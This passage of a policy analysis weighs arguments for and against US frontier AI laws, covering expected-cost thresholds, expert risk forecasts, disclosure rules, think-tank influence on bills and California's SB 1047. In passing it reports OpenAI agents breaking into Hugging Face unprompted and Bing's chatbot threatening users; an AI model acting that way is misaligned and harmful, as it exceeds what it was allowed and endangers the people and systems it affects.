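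Only the most worried expert would pass the safety law, while two of the four would pass the disclosure law. If the lowest estimate is right, the safety law wastes $199 million a year and the disclosure law wastes $9.8 million. A legislator who doesn't know which expert to believe would lose much less by being wrong about the disclosure law.

Whether the estimates justify either law depends on which average lawmakers use. The ordinary mean is 2.8 percent, which justifies both laws. The median is 0.55 percent, which barely justifies the disclosure law. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference as equally large at either end of the scale, is 0.3 percent and justifies neither. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on AI forecasts, Bates warns that means are misleading when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

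The ordinary mean is still correct for a legislator who trusts the four experts equally and cares only about the average outcome, because a small chance of a large loss raises the expected loss. But the most worried expert accounts for 90 percent of that mean. If the committee had not invited that person, the mean would have been 0.37 percent, and neither law would have passed.

Uncertainty about r, the share of the risk that a law removes, matters just as much. If a disclosure law removed only 0.5 percent of the risk, its break-even probability would rise to 2 percent, the same as the safety law's. No frontier AI law has been in force long enough for anyone to measure r. Critics who expect companies to treat safety plans as paperwork in effect assume that r is close to zero. If they are right, that would count against a disclosure law however likely disaster was.

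### Can forecasters supply the probability?

Some published estimates of AI risk come from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider it the best exercise of its kind but find its numbers useless for policy. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. A quarter of the experts said 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter said 12 percent or more. The median among "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, was 0.38 percent. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

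None of these figures can be used in the formula directly. They cover nearly eight decades, so even 12 percent comes to only about 0.16 percent a year if the risk is constant. They also concern extinction, which is much less likely than a $100 billion disaster but would be far worse.

Scoring rules can't identify the better forecasters of very rare events, because they barely penalise exaggerated probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1 percent. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster had the better score under one common rule, and around a trillion under another. The first rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure does better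 to guess high.

They suspect that selection also pushes the estimates up, since people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. This is plausible, but the estimates could also be biased downward. People who think a technology will kill everyone may refuse to work on it, and researchers may understate the risk to protect their careers.

Legislators who reject the invented safety law because of its cost are acting as though p is below 2 percent, even if they never estimate it.

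Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is restrictions on open models, which would cause some companies and users to lose much more than others. But a government that allows a risky release also exposes people to a danger they could reasonably refuse. The principle works better as a demand that officials explain their reasons than as a general presumption against rules.

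### Policies that help whatever the probability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that instead of acting on forecasts, governments should make reducing uncertainty a policy goal. They want governments to deal with catastrophic risks by relying on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from shocks. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence could make matters much worse.

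Some resilience measures pay for themselves even if p is zero. Suppose a government spends $50 million a year on repairing old software in hospitals, which prevents $60 million in losses from ordinary criminals. The programme would be worthwhile even if AI added nothing to the danger, and more valuable if AI made attacks easier. Bommasani and colleagues recommend better computer security as part of an "immune system" for society.

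But resilience helps most when society survives the first shock and can learn from it, which the most feared disasters might not allow. Defences can also take years to build. If the trend the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 held, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow roughly 34-fold in two years.

Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces a May 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. According to Stephen Downes, a blogger who mostly disagrees with them, they object to extraordinary interventions because these restrict activity based on anticipated harms, limit the liberty of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal governance processes.

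The objection about responsibility is strongest for misuse, where a criminal chooses to attack and the developer only supplied the tool. It is much weaker for loss of control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months after the essay appeared, no outside criminal had told them to. The objection about bypassing normal governance applies to emergency decrees but hardly to a bill that Congress debates and passes.

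### Trade-offs and very small probabilities

In *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel starts with the harm that caution can do. He gives the example of golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. Some estimates suggest that regulation delayed it by as much as ten years and that many people in poor countries died as a result. In the formula, harm of this kind belongs in C. If the invented safety law also delayed $800 million a year in medical and other benefits, C would be $1 billion and the break-even probability would rise from 2 to 10 percent.

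Broughel also objects to using huge potential losses to justify almost any cost. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each puts the loss from extinction at $80 quadrillion. The original safety law would then pay for itself if it cut a yearly extinction risk of one in 40 million by 10 percent. He calls such reasoning "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades the philosopher Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

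Broughel would set the cost-benefit calculation aside in such cases and ask advocates to show empirically that the problem exists and that their solution would work. This requirement is a good defence against invented dangers, since anyone can make up a disaster with a tiny probability, but it would also exclude a real danger that nobody could demonstrate in advance. The comparison also fits frontier AI law less well than it first appears to. The median AI expert's 3 percent is not a tiny probability, and a $100 billion disaster can justify a law without appealing to extinction. The dispute then returns to whether the experts' estimates are meaningful.

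Broughel concludes that resilience should be the default, based partly on a table of eight scenarios. In the table, resilience is the best approach in four scenarios, and either resilience or prevention might be best in the other four. But in two of the first four, advanced AI is impossible or harmless, and in the other two, prevention cannot succeed. In all the contested cases, where the danger is real and prevention is possible, either approach might be best, so the number of scenarios favoring resilience doesn't help a legislator choose between the two in those cases.

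He is more moderate than this default suggests, since he accepts strict precautions against harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. He also thinks restrictions would be reasonable if software was likely to make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He prefers to "wait and see" about most risks. He concedes that this may not work for existential risks, but presumes that there would be early signs. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 could reasonably count as one. Anyone who takes his approach now has to say whether they accept it as an early sign and, if not, what they would accept.

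### The reply: a high standard can hide risks

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence but argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the truth. Some of the bias comes from what companies disclose. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Some comes from what researchers find easy to measure. For example, they can count a model's openly prejudiced statements more easily than they can detect subtle associations.

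A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before its tenth killed the crew, and those successes encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings.

A high standard of evidence can also delay action on present harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a technology adviser, who called rules on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" because he saw no massive evidence of such discrimination. People who support anti-discrimination laws but reject frontier AI laws for lack of evidence may find the same argument used against the laws they support.

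Most controversially, Casper and colleagues suggest that the AI industry could call for more research in order to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. They present three anonymous quotations, on tobacco in 1965, climate in 1990 and AI in 2024, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also point out that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 appeal for evidence had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect, including Meta and several AI start-ups. The 17 later added a note saying that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies.

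The tobacco analogy fits the tactic of asking for more evidence, but the evidence available is different. By 1965 large numbers of smokers had died of lung cancer, and researchers could compare them with non-smokers. The industry was disputing what had caused those deaths. No AI catastrophe has caused deaths that researchers could count, so asking for better evidence about AI is much more reasonable than it was for cigarettes.

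Climate change is a closer match to AI, because scientists predicted much of the damage before they could detect it. But they based their predictions on the physics of greenhouse gases, and there is no comparable theory of how AI systems might escape control. Broughel uses the same history to argue the opposite, taking the debate over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as a model of how to question an uncertain danger.

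Another difference is that leaders of AI companies have publicly warned about the dangers of AI, whereas tobacco and oil companies denied the dangers of their products. Casper and colleagues also chose examples in which the doubters turned out to be wrong, and a list of false alarms would make demands for evidence look wise. The strongest part of the comparison is that in each case the industry controls much of the information needed to settle the argument.

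The advocacy group Center for AI Policy cites different precedents. Geologists expected Mount St. Helens to erupt in 1980 although it had been quiet for over a century, and US agencies had clues about the plot before the attacks of 11 September 2001. These examples show that people can foresee an event without recent cases to count. But geologists had physical signs and the volcano's older eruptions to study, and the clues about the plot look clear partly because people now know which warnings came true.

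### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what a company may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process rules, often called evidence-generating policy, require a company to document and disclose what it is doing, as a nutrition labeling requirement does. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

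*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* proposes 15 goals of this sort:

- Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks.
- Developers would register frontier models and document nine further matters: basic facts about each model, their own risk assessments, outside assessments, plans to reduce risk, monitoring after release, security, computing use, shutdown procedures and serious incidents.
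- The public would see edited versions of most of these documents, regulators would see full ones, and courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors.
- The law would require labels on AI-generated content and protect whistleblowers.

Several of these measures, such as safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, are now in the states' frontier laws.

The information a disclosure law produces can justify it even if the law prevents no harm by itself. In the invented example, suppose legislators think there is a 1 in 4 chance that p is 5 percent and a 3 in 4 chance that it is 0.1 percent. The safety law would produce a net gain of $300 million a year in the first case and a net loss of $190 million a year in the second. On average it would lose $67.5 million a year, so they should not pass it yet. If they could find out which case was true, they would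 pass it only when p was 5 percent, for an average gain of $75 million a year. Even if disclosure had only a 1 in 5 chance of showing which case was true, the information would be worth $15 million a year, more than the $10 million that disclosure costs.

The value of this information depends on whether legislators are willing to change their minds. It would be worth nothing if sceptics dismissed every alarming report and worried legislators ignored years of reassuring ones.

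Process rules may also be less harmless than their supporters say. Broughel warns that disclosure becomes burdensome if it brings intrusive audits or exposes trade secrets. The proposal to let courts compare companies' documents would do more than add paperwork, because a company that took fewer precautions than its rivals could lose a lawsuit over it. Common practice would in effect become a legal standard. Casper and colleagues welcome that pressure, but a critic could fairly call it an indirect form of substantive regulation.

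Critics object that disclosure leads to heavier laws. Supporters answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators. This is a good answer as long as the information is balanced, but incident reports record only what went wrong. Legislators would also need to know how widely people used a model to tell whether ten incidents were many or few.

The rules may also miss the evidence they are meant to collect. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* finds important limits in the European duty to report incidents, and argues that regulators will need to interpret it in light of its purpose if they want to learn of events like the Hugging Face attack. It cites two other incidents from May and June 2026 that became known only later, including a breach of an Australian government health portal. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI considers voluntary reporting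 by companies insufficient and wants mandatory reporting, with a power to investigate.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early. Suppose a model adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly probability of the $100 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $500 million a year. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and discovers the danger after a year, it can end the risk by withdrawing the model. But if it has published the weights, it can't recall the copies. If the model stays dangerous for ten years, the expected loss comes to $5 billion.

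Laws can also be hard to undo. Broughel notes that governments add rules without repealing old ones, and he would want any licensing scheme to expire unless there was strong evidence that it worked. The deaths of people waiting for a delayed medicine are irreversible too. When lawmakers expect better information, they have reason to choose the option that leaves them more choices later, which may be either a temporary restriction or a delay in legislating.

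Salib used this kind of reasoning to defend New York's RAISE Act in 2025. He argued that Congress could still override state laws if they multiplied and became a burden, but that the ten-year ban on state AI laws it was then considering would have left the country unprotected while AI changed rapidly. He also thought critics waiting for a better federal law were unlikely to get one soon. By December 2026, Congress had produced several serious proposals but passed none.

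*Radical Optionality* applies the argument to government itself. Officials need years to hire experts and build the capacity to oversee advanced AI, so a government that starts only when the danger is clear will have fewer options. Starting early is relatively cheap insurance, but the case for hurrying depends on another forecast, that transformative AI could plausibly arrive within ten years.

### If-then commitments

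People who disagree about when a danger will arrive may still agree on what to do if it does. An if-then commitment sets out in advance which protections must be in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability. Bommasani and colleagues asked for a "blueprint" that would match possible findings to policy responses. The newsletter Transformer observed that this closely resembled commitments that METR, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky and others were already developing.

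Karnofsky gives the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. Once a model could do this, its developer could release it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer would also have to protect the weights well enough that terrorists were very unlikely to steal them. Until then, the developer would only have to plan and keep testing.

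A government could leave such commitments voluntary, require companies to write and follow their own, or write them itself. Transformer preferred the second option, which SB 1047 had taken. It argued that companies under competitive pressure might ignore voluntary promises, but that nobody knew enough about dangerous capabilities to put specific triggers into law. It also warned that if legislators waited for a model to cross a danger threshold before starting work, a law might take another 24 months.

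If-then commitments postpone the argument about evidence, but whoever writes the "if" still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose a rule applies once AI doubles a beginner's chance of success at a typical laboratory task on the way to making a virus. Hong and colleagues' best estimate fell short of a doubling, but their data can't rule one out. The rule would therefore take effect if the developer had to show that the model hadn't crossed the line, but not if regulators had to show that it had. Anthropic leaned towards putting the burden of proof on the developer when it switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. A sceptical legislator would probably put it on regulators, at least for a rule that kept a model off the market.

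## How do research organisations get their ideas into bills?

Legislators often get help drafting bills from research organisations (think tanks, policy institutes and research nonprofits), which lend them staff, write model bills, advise the officials who prepare executive orders, and supply ideas such as the compute threshold. Both supporters and opponents of frontier AI laws do this. Drafting matters because whoever drafts a rule can decide who bears the burden of proof. The organisations' access is easy to document, but tracing particular words in a bill to them is much harder. The clearest cases of copying come from campaigns on discrimination and a "right to compute", neither of which aimed to prevent a catastrophe.

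### Three accounts from political science

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon describes problems, proposals and politics as three streams that develop mostly independently. Specialists refine proposals for years while few legislators pay attention. Then a disaster or an election opens a "policy window", and people with a proposal ready can present it as a solution to the current problem. If Kingdon is right, a model AI bill could fail completely when it first appears and still shape a law after an event like the Hugging Face attack.

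Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them because legislators care about more issues than their staff can handle. A lobbyist who brings free research and draft text lets an ally do more. On this theory, research organisations mainly help offices that already worry about AI or already oppose regulating it, and the help changes how much those offices do on AI more than what they believe.

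In 1992 Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, and standards of evidence. When officials face a technical problem they don't understand, such a network can define the problem for them. If Haas is right, the same concepts should appear in the laws of different governments, even where nobody copied the wording.

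Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied this idea to AI safety in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They studied web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities sustain a community with roots in effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or time. They say members of this community then spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which helps explain why people in separate institutions use the same vocabulary. But the paper doesn't trace any clause of a bill to the community. Climate scientists are also an epistemic community, and experts can share an outlook because it is correct.

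### What counts as proof

Copied text is the best evidence of influence, because two people rarely write the same long sentence by chance. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, compared the wording of 1,804 state and federal AI bills with that of model bills. It found that the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress, was very similar to a model from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. A handful of other bills each year also resembled that model. Others resembled a model bill from Workday, a company that sells software for managing staff, though far fewer did in 2025.

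Both of those models concern automated decisions about people, so this copying has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Pham and colleagues would miss borrowed text that a committee had already removed, because they used only the latest version of each bill. Their method would also miss ideas that a legislator had reworded, and matching words can't show who copied whom.

An amendment is good evidence of influence if an organisation proposed it in writing and the next version of the bill contains it. Accounts from the staff who wrote a bill can also be useful, though congressional offices have reason to play down outside help and organisations have reason to exaggerate it to donors. Meetings, fellowships, endorsements and invitations to hearings are evidence only of access.

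### Placed staff: the Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trains people with technical knowledge and pays them to work as fellows in government or at a think tank for a year or two. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) reported that more than a dozen AI fellows had such posts. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the work on AI legislation under the majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked on two congressional committees and in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, provided Horizon's first funding.

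According to Politico, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in Congress and federal agencies. Like Horizon, the American Association for the Advancement of Science and TechCongress fund technology fellows in Congress.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because fellows could work on laws that affected their funder's interests. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who later co-wrote the text-matching study, dismissed the worry about cataclysm as "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely such events were. His objection was mainly that nobody can estimate the probability. He also feared that Congress, which has a short attention span for technology, would focus on the wrong problem.

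Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no policy goals, doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and doesn't direct fellows to particular offices. Politico found mixed evidence on screening in an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

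Zwetsloot explained the placements in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Most fellows earn a base salary of $105,000, well below what technology companies pay. After about ten weeks of part-time training, fellows and host offices talk and decide whether they are a good match. Because both sides choose, a fellow who worries about AI is likely to end up with a senator who does too, without Horizon steering anyone. Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict this pattern.

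Young's office said its fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking", and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on a law about semiconductors and science funding. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Open Philanthropy, however, said on its website that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation". Politico established that fellows were in a position to influence bills, but it did not identify any provision that a fellow wrote. The licensing plan, which Blumenthal had announced with Senator Josh Hawley, was still only a one-page framework in May 2025, according to Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy.

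Horizon later placed more fellows with Republicans than with Democrats. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has also recruited Horizon fellows.

One of the Republican hosts, Senator Jim Banks, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped. Many people who worry about AI risk favour limits on chip exports, as do many who worry about China, so the bill's aims don't show where it came from. A source close to Horizon said that the fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays against heavy AI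 regulation.

### A model bill with no sponsor

The Center for AI Policy worked more openly, writing a whole bill and asking Congress to pass it. It announced this model law on advanced AI in April 2024 (Center for AI Policy, 2024). Its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) combined permits for developers with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a new government office and emergency powers. The group linked the bill to part of an action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI, so the ideas had already passed through another organisation. A second version, *Model Legislation* (2025), kept the permits but based them on private audits. Green-Lowe says this change was meant to appeal to Republicans.

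No member of Congress appears to have introduced either version. Green-Lowe gives several reasons why Congress was slow to act on such proposals. Members were barely willing to discuss binding duties on American developers, and most offices want to support only bills that have a good chance of passing. Staff kept asking what other groups thought and which part of the public the Center represented. Congress was also busy with wars, leadership fights and an election.

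He thinks the best chance came in spring 2023, when warnings from prominent AI figures alarmed Congress but the AI safety movement had no concrete policy to offer. The Center started that June with four volunteers, none with political experience, and released its bill ten months later. Kingdon would say the window had closed. A less sympathetic explanation is that the bill covered too much, since members could support a narrower measure without backing permits, liability and emergency powers together.

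The Center may have had more success with other people's bills. Green-Lowe says it held 406 meetings with congressional offices, and three offices accepted its edits to their draft legislation. The edits would, for instance, have given a safety office more power or kept its officials financially independent. None of those bills passed. He doesn't name the offices, so outsiders can't compare the drafts and have only his word, given in an appeal for donations. Outsiders could check another of his claims, though it doesn't involve a bill. He says a letter from Rep. Tom Kean Jr. to AI company heads echoed the Center's survey of candidates.

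The Center for AI Policy had two lobbyists for all 535 members of Congress and a budget of about $1.6 million a year. Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024. The center has since run out of money and stopped most of its work, though it still offers to review draft bills.

Its 2025 text nevertheless resembles the leading proposals of December 2026, which also combine outside checks on developers with a government power to block dangerous models. Green-Lowe had hoped for this kind of delayed effect, writing that the aim was to have a well-understood plan ready if a "warning shot" made Congress want to act. But many people had proposed audits by then, and Illinois had enacted them, so crediting the Center would require matching text or an account from someone who helped write the later bills.

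### Advice to the White House

An organisation that advises the president's staff may not need to find a legislator to sponsor a bill. RAND, the think tank behind the 2024 study of planned biological attacks, tried both this route and Congress. In April 2023 RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman told Politico that Alstott asked this because the proposal was not yet final.

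Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. Senator Mitt Romney said that the testimony of Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney and three colleagues published a framework the following April, and in December 2024 they turned it into a bill on the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. This is better evidence of influence than a meeting, because a legislator publicly described the testimony's effect on him and then acted on the subject. But "underscored" suggests that Romney was already afraid, so the testimony may have strengthened an ally's resolve, as Hall and Deardorff would expect, without changing his mind.

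RAND probably had more effect on President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The Washington Examiner reported that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, said at an internal meeting that month that the organisation's analyses had "informed" a "key executive action expected from the White House next week". Politico reported in December that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order, citing a recording of the meeting and an unnamed AI researcher. Both Matheny and Alstott had worked in the Biden White House, so they knew the officials involved.

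Matheny had first-hand knowledge, but he was also a chief executive telling his staff that their work mattered. His statement shows that RAND contributed to the order, but it does not show that the order would have been different without RAND. The order did not require licences, so it did not adopt the heavier proposal that Alstott had circulated. RAND says its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis.

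Critics of frontier AI laws have used this route too. Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 while working at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He joined the Trump White House in April 2025 and was the main staff drafter of its AI Action Plan, published that July.

### Where the compute threshold came from

The compute threshold is probably the research community's most successful contribution to AI law. Researchers had been measuring the computation used to train large models for years before it appeared in a statute, and by early 2023 some were studying how governments might use it to monitor training. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors, argued for safety standards, registration and possibly licensing for the most capable models. One simple way it suggested to identify those models was by training computation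 above a set amount, for example 10²⁶ operations.

Biden's order used the same number less than four months later, as the threshold until the Commerce Department worked out a better definition. The order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

California's SB 1047 used the order's compute threshold in 2024. After Trump revoked the order, state legislators kept the threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and it also appears in the federal FRONTIER Act. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. EU negotiators added them in 2023 and set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations.

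The two thresholds differ partly because governments wanted to cover different models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The American threshold was about five times that figure, so it applied only to future models, while the European one covered GPT-4 from the start.

Haas's theory fits this history well. Governments with different legal systems adopted the same definition of the problem, and the EU took the concept but not the American number. *Frontier AI Regulation* may not have been the source of the figure in Biden's order, though, since officials were consulting many of the same experts. Think tanks also didn't develop the concept alone. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, whose models the thresholds would cover, helped write the paper.

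### A pause on state laws

An idea from opponents of AI regulation reached a bill in a similar way. In May 2024 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a "learning period moratorium", during which governments would hold off on new AI rules. He cited earlier pauses by Congress on internet taxes and on safety rules for private spaceflight. A year later, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. The House passed the bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

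Several organisations supplied arguments for that position. Thierer testified to a House subcommittee the same month the House voted. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit in Utah, publicly defended the ban. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute estimated the compliance costs that City Journal used to argue against AI regulation. The Cato Institute's advice to the new Congress also favours light rules, and its magazine on regulation has covered model state bills.

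The evidence here is about as strong as for the compute threshold. Thierer published the idea first, and a bill containing a version of it followed. However, companies also wanted relief from state laws, and legislators could have thought of a moratorium themselves. Publishing and testifying show access and effort. The Senate vote also shows that an organisation's success in getting an idea into a bill may be a poor guide to the bill's chances.

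### The right to compute

Right-to-compute bills provide the clearest evidence of copying by opponents of AI regulation. Montana passed the first such law. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that Senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored it and the governor signed it on 16 April 2025. Zolnikov had earlier passed a law protecting Bitcoin miners, so the idea comes partly from cryptocurrency politics.

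The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation in which state legislators and private-sector members vote on model bills, has its own version, the *Right to Compute Act*. It allows a state to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Its examples of compelling interests include preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, dealing with nuisances from data centres, and requiring risk plans where AI controls critical infrastructure.

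This puts the burden of proof on the government. If a state with such a law later required a permit to train any model using more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer could sue, and the state would have to show that the permit was necessary and that nothing less restrictive would work. That would be hard to show for a danger that has not yet occurred. A duty to publish a safety plan would be easier to defend, because it arguably doesn't restrict the use of a computer at all. A later legislature could still repeal or override an ordinary statute, and ALEC's text doesn't affect federal law.

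R Street Institute's *'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* describes ALEC's model bill as "essentially identical" to Montana's law. The opening recitals in the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) match ALEC's word for word apart from the state's name. ALEC probably copied Montana, because its text uses Montana's bracketed references to "sections 1 through 7", except in the title clause, which refers to nine sections. Thierer told R Street that he had promoted the general idea for 34 years but had not helped to write the original bill.

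ALEC then offered the bill to other states. It released a toolkit with seven model policies in March 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). ALEC (2026) puts the Right to Compute Act under its first step for states. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) recommends the same act and refers readers to Montana's law and ALEC's model.

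Outside groups also write some of ALEC's model bills. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025) says that the alliance drafted a bill against special taxes on AI, which ALEC's members adopted in July 2025. This attribution comes from the drafter itself, so it doesn't depend on matching the bill's wording to other texts. The Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* reports that a Federalist Society project called ALEC's model AI legislation "the best option for states".

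New Hampshire's HB 1124 shows how the campaign worked. The bill's findings, reproduced in New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026), closely follow ALEC's but add references to the state constitution. ALEC's policy director submitted testimony dated 29 January to a House committee, *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute* (Morabito, 2026). *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), from the technology trade group NetChoice, has the same date.

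The committee approved the bill 15 to 0 and the full House passed it unanimously, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), which urged the state Senate to pass it too. The Senate voted in May, and the bill went to further study instead of becoming law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

In Ohio, the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank from Michigan, asked legislators to bring a similar bill closer to Montana's definition of a compelling government interest. The Center named the clause and gave the wording it wanted, so comparing its request with the next version of the bill could settle whether it influenced the text.

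## Why did California reject SB 1047 and then pass SB 53?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills, and both concern AI catastrophes that have not happened. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent such catastrophes, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Comparing the successive texts shows fairly clearly which changes critics won, but not always which critics were responsible.

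### The bill of February 2024

In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), Wiener recalled that he had published an outline in September 2023 to gather comments. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, lists the bill's three sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In California, sponsors are outside groups that promote a bill and often help to draft it. The Action Fund is linked to the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction.

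The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any others likely to perform about as well. It set no minimum cost. Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", with a margin for safety. This meant the ability to enable any of these harms:

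- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person
- other threats of similar severity

The bill also covered only harms that would be much harder to cause without such a model, so it included a test of marginal risk from the start.

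A developer that couldn't rule out these capabilities would have had to secure the model, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. It could not have begun training while an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. The penalty could have been 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Developers would also have had to certify some of their findings, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

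This version depended on forecasts more than any other, because a developer had to judge what a model might do before the model existed. Wiener told the committee that existing models "do not yet possess hazardous capabilities" but showed warning signs, and that no model trained so far had reached his threshold. By his account, the bill was speculative in the second sense, because the capabilities it addressed did not yet exist.

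### "Speculative fiction" and the experts' reply

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 forced developers "to engage in speculative fiction about imagined threats". The committee's staff replied that leading academics and company heads had publicly said the opposite. They quoted two pioneers of modern AI who supported the bill. Geoffrey Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth", and Yoshua Bengio called the bill a practical way to have powerful systems tested.

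This reply showed that serious people held the fear, which is enough to answer the charge that it was fiction. It didn't show that they were right, and the staff cited no measurement of a dangerous capability. They quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on whether to wait for such evidence. It predicted that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. So a think tank supplied the argument where the bill had the least evidence.

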